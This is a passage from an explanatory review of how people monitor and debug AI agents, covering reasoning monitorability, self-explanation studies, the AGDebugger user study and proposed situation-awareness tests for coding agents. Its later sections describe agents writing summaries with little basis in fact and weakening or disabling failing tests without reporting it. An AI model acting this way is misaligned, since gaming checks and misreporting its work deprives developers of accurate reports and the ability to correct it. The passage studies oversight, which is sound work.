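A model's written reasoning can also leave things out because the model didn't need to write them down. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people and software monitor AI systems are weakening.

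A user can also ask the model why it did something. Karvonen and colleagues tried to make these answers more accurate by training models on the results of the prompt-editing experiments. The training made models much better at predicting whether a given edit would change their behaviour, but training them to explain their behaviour freely was less successful. The explanations helped weaker AI models predict what would happen, but misled stronger ones with confident claims that were often wrong.

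The models also showed no special insight into themselves. When the researchers trained two small models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. This may not hold for larger models, but for now a model's explanation of its own mistake deserves about as much trust as an explanation from another model that has seen the same evidence.

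Written reasoning can still give a developer ideas to test. If a model writes that it is following a rule in its instructions, the developer can run the model 30 times with the rule and 30 times without it, then compare the results. None of these experiments measured whether people check in this way or stop once they have read a plausible reason.

### Debugging a team of agents

The clearest evidence about people comes from *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson et al., 2025), a study of software for debugging AI agents. The researchers first interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who complained about having to read long logs and restart an agent from the beginning to test every change.

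The researchers then built AGDebugger for teams of agents that work together by sending each other messages. In the team they studied, one agent planned the work and the other four browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. Users of AGDebugger could:

- read the messages and step through them one at a time
- pause the team and send a message to any agent
- edit an earlier message and rerun the work from there
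- compare the reruns in a diagram
- change an agent's instructions or the language model it used.

Agents change as they work, so rerunning them from the middle means restoring their earlier state as well as deleting the later messages. AGDebugger therefore saves each agent's state before every message. It can return the web browser to the page it was visiting, but it can't unsend an email.

In the first part of the user study, six people with experience of language models looked for errors in two failed runs. They used the full version of AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets or the diagram for the other. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although five of the six preferred the full one.

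They had only 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before they tried an edit. Even the shorter log, at 6,368 words, would take about 27 minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. The extra features may have failed to improve the descriptions because people had so little time left to use them.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to get one of the runs to produce the right answer. Two succeeded. In one run, the agents had failed to find how many at-bats a baseball player had in 1977, and participants typically made edits such as telling the web agent to sort the table of statistics before reading it. More than half of the 24 edits made instructions more specific in this way. Nobody changed an agent's settings, apparently because they feared breaking something they didn't understand.

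Participants gave the reset feature an average of 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and said it taught them how the agents worked, but Epperson and colleagues didn't test whether it had. This part of the study also had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether more or fewer than two people would have succeeded by restarting the team from scratch.

A rerun that succeeds after an edit may have succeeded by luck, because language models can respond differently to the same prompt. If the team would get the right answer in one rerun out of five without any changes, somebody who tested five useless edits once each would have a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of seeing at least one "work". Participants said they were often unsure whether an edit had had any effect. To find out, they would have needed to repeat the run several times with the edit and several times without it, as Karvonen and colleagues did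 for single answers.

The study tested diagnosis and repair but not detection, because participants knew that the runs had failed and what the right answer was. Each edit corrected only that run, so the developer would still have to change the agents to prevent the same failure in later runs.

### Keeping track of a coding agent

A developer who lets an agent write software for an hour doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong. To notice a problem, the developer needs to know what the agent has done, so the task involves situation awareness as much as debugging.

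Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that agents make this kind of awareness harder to maintain. An agent can change its plan partway through a task or write a fluent summary of its work that has little basis in fact. An update can also change how it behaves from one week to the next, so the developer's mental model goes out of date. Lou and colleagues propose measuring how well the person's expectations match the agent's, but their paper is a commentary and reports no such measurements. A match would not be enough, because the developer and the agent could both wrongly expect the program to work.

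The existing instruments could measure a developer's awareness directly. SAGAT's biggest practical problem is that many tasks can't be stopped, but an experimenter can pause a coding agent at any moment. The experimenter could then hide the screen and ask the developer which parts of the program the agent has changed, why it abandoned its first approach and what it will do next. The experimenter could check the first answer against records of the code, but checking the second would require rerunning the agent under altered conditions, as with the warehouse robots.

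Projection probes would need a different kind of answer key, because no single prediction is correct when the agent can act differently each time it runs. If the experimenter restarts the agent 20 times from the same point, it might fix the program in 13 runs and weaken the failing test in the other seven. It would be better to ask the developer how likely the agent is to fix the program, and to score the answer by its distance from 65%.

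For facts about the code that are easy to look up, it makes more sense to leave the records visible and time the developer's answers, as SPAM does. The most realistic test would be to plant an error in the agent's work, such as a disabled test that the agent's summary doesn't mention, and see whether the developer finds it before approving the code. Some of the work should contain no planted error, so the experimenter can also count false alarms.
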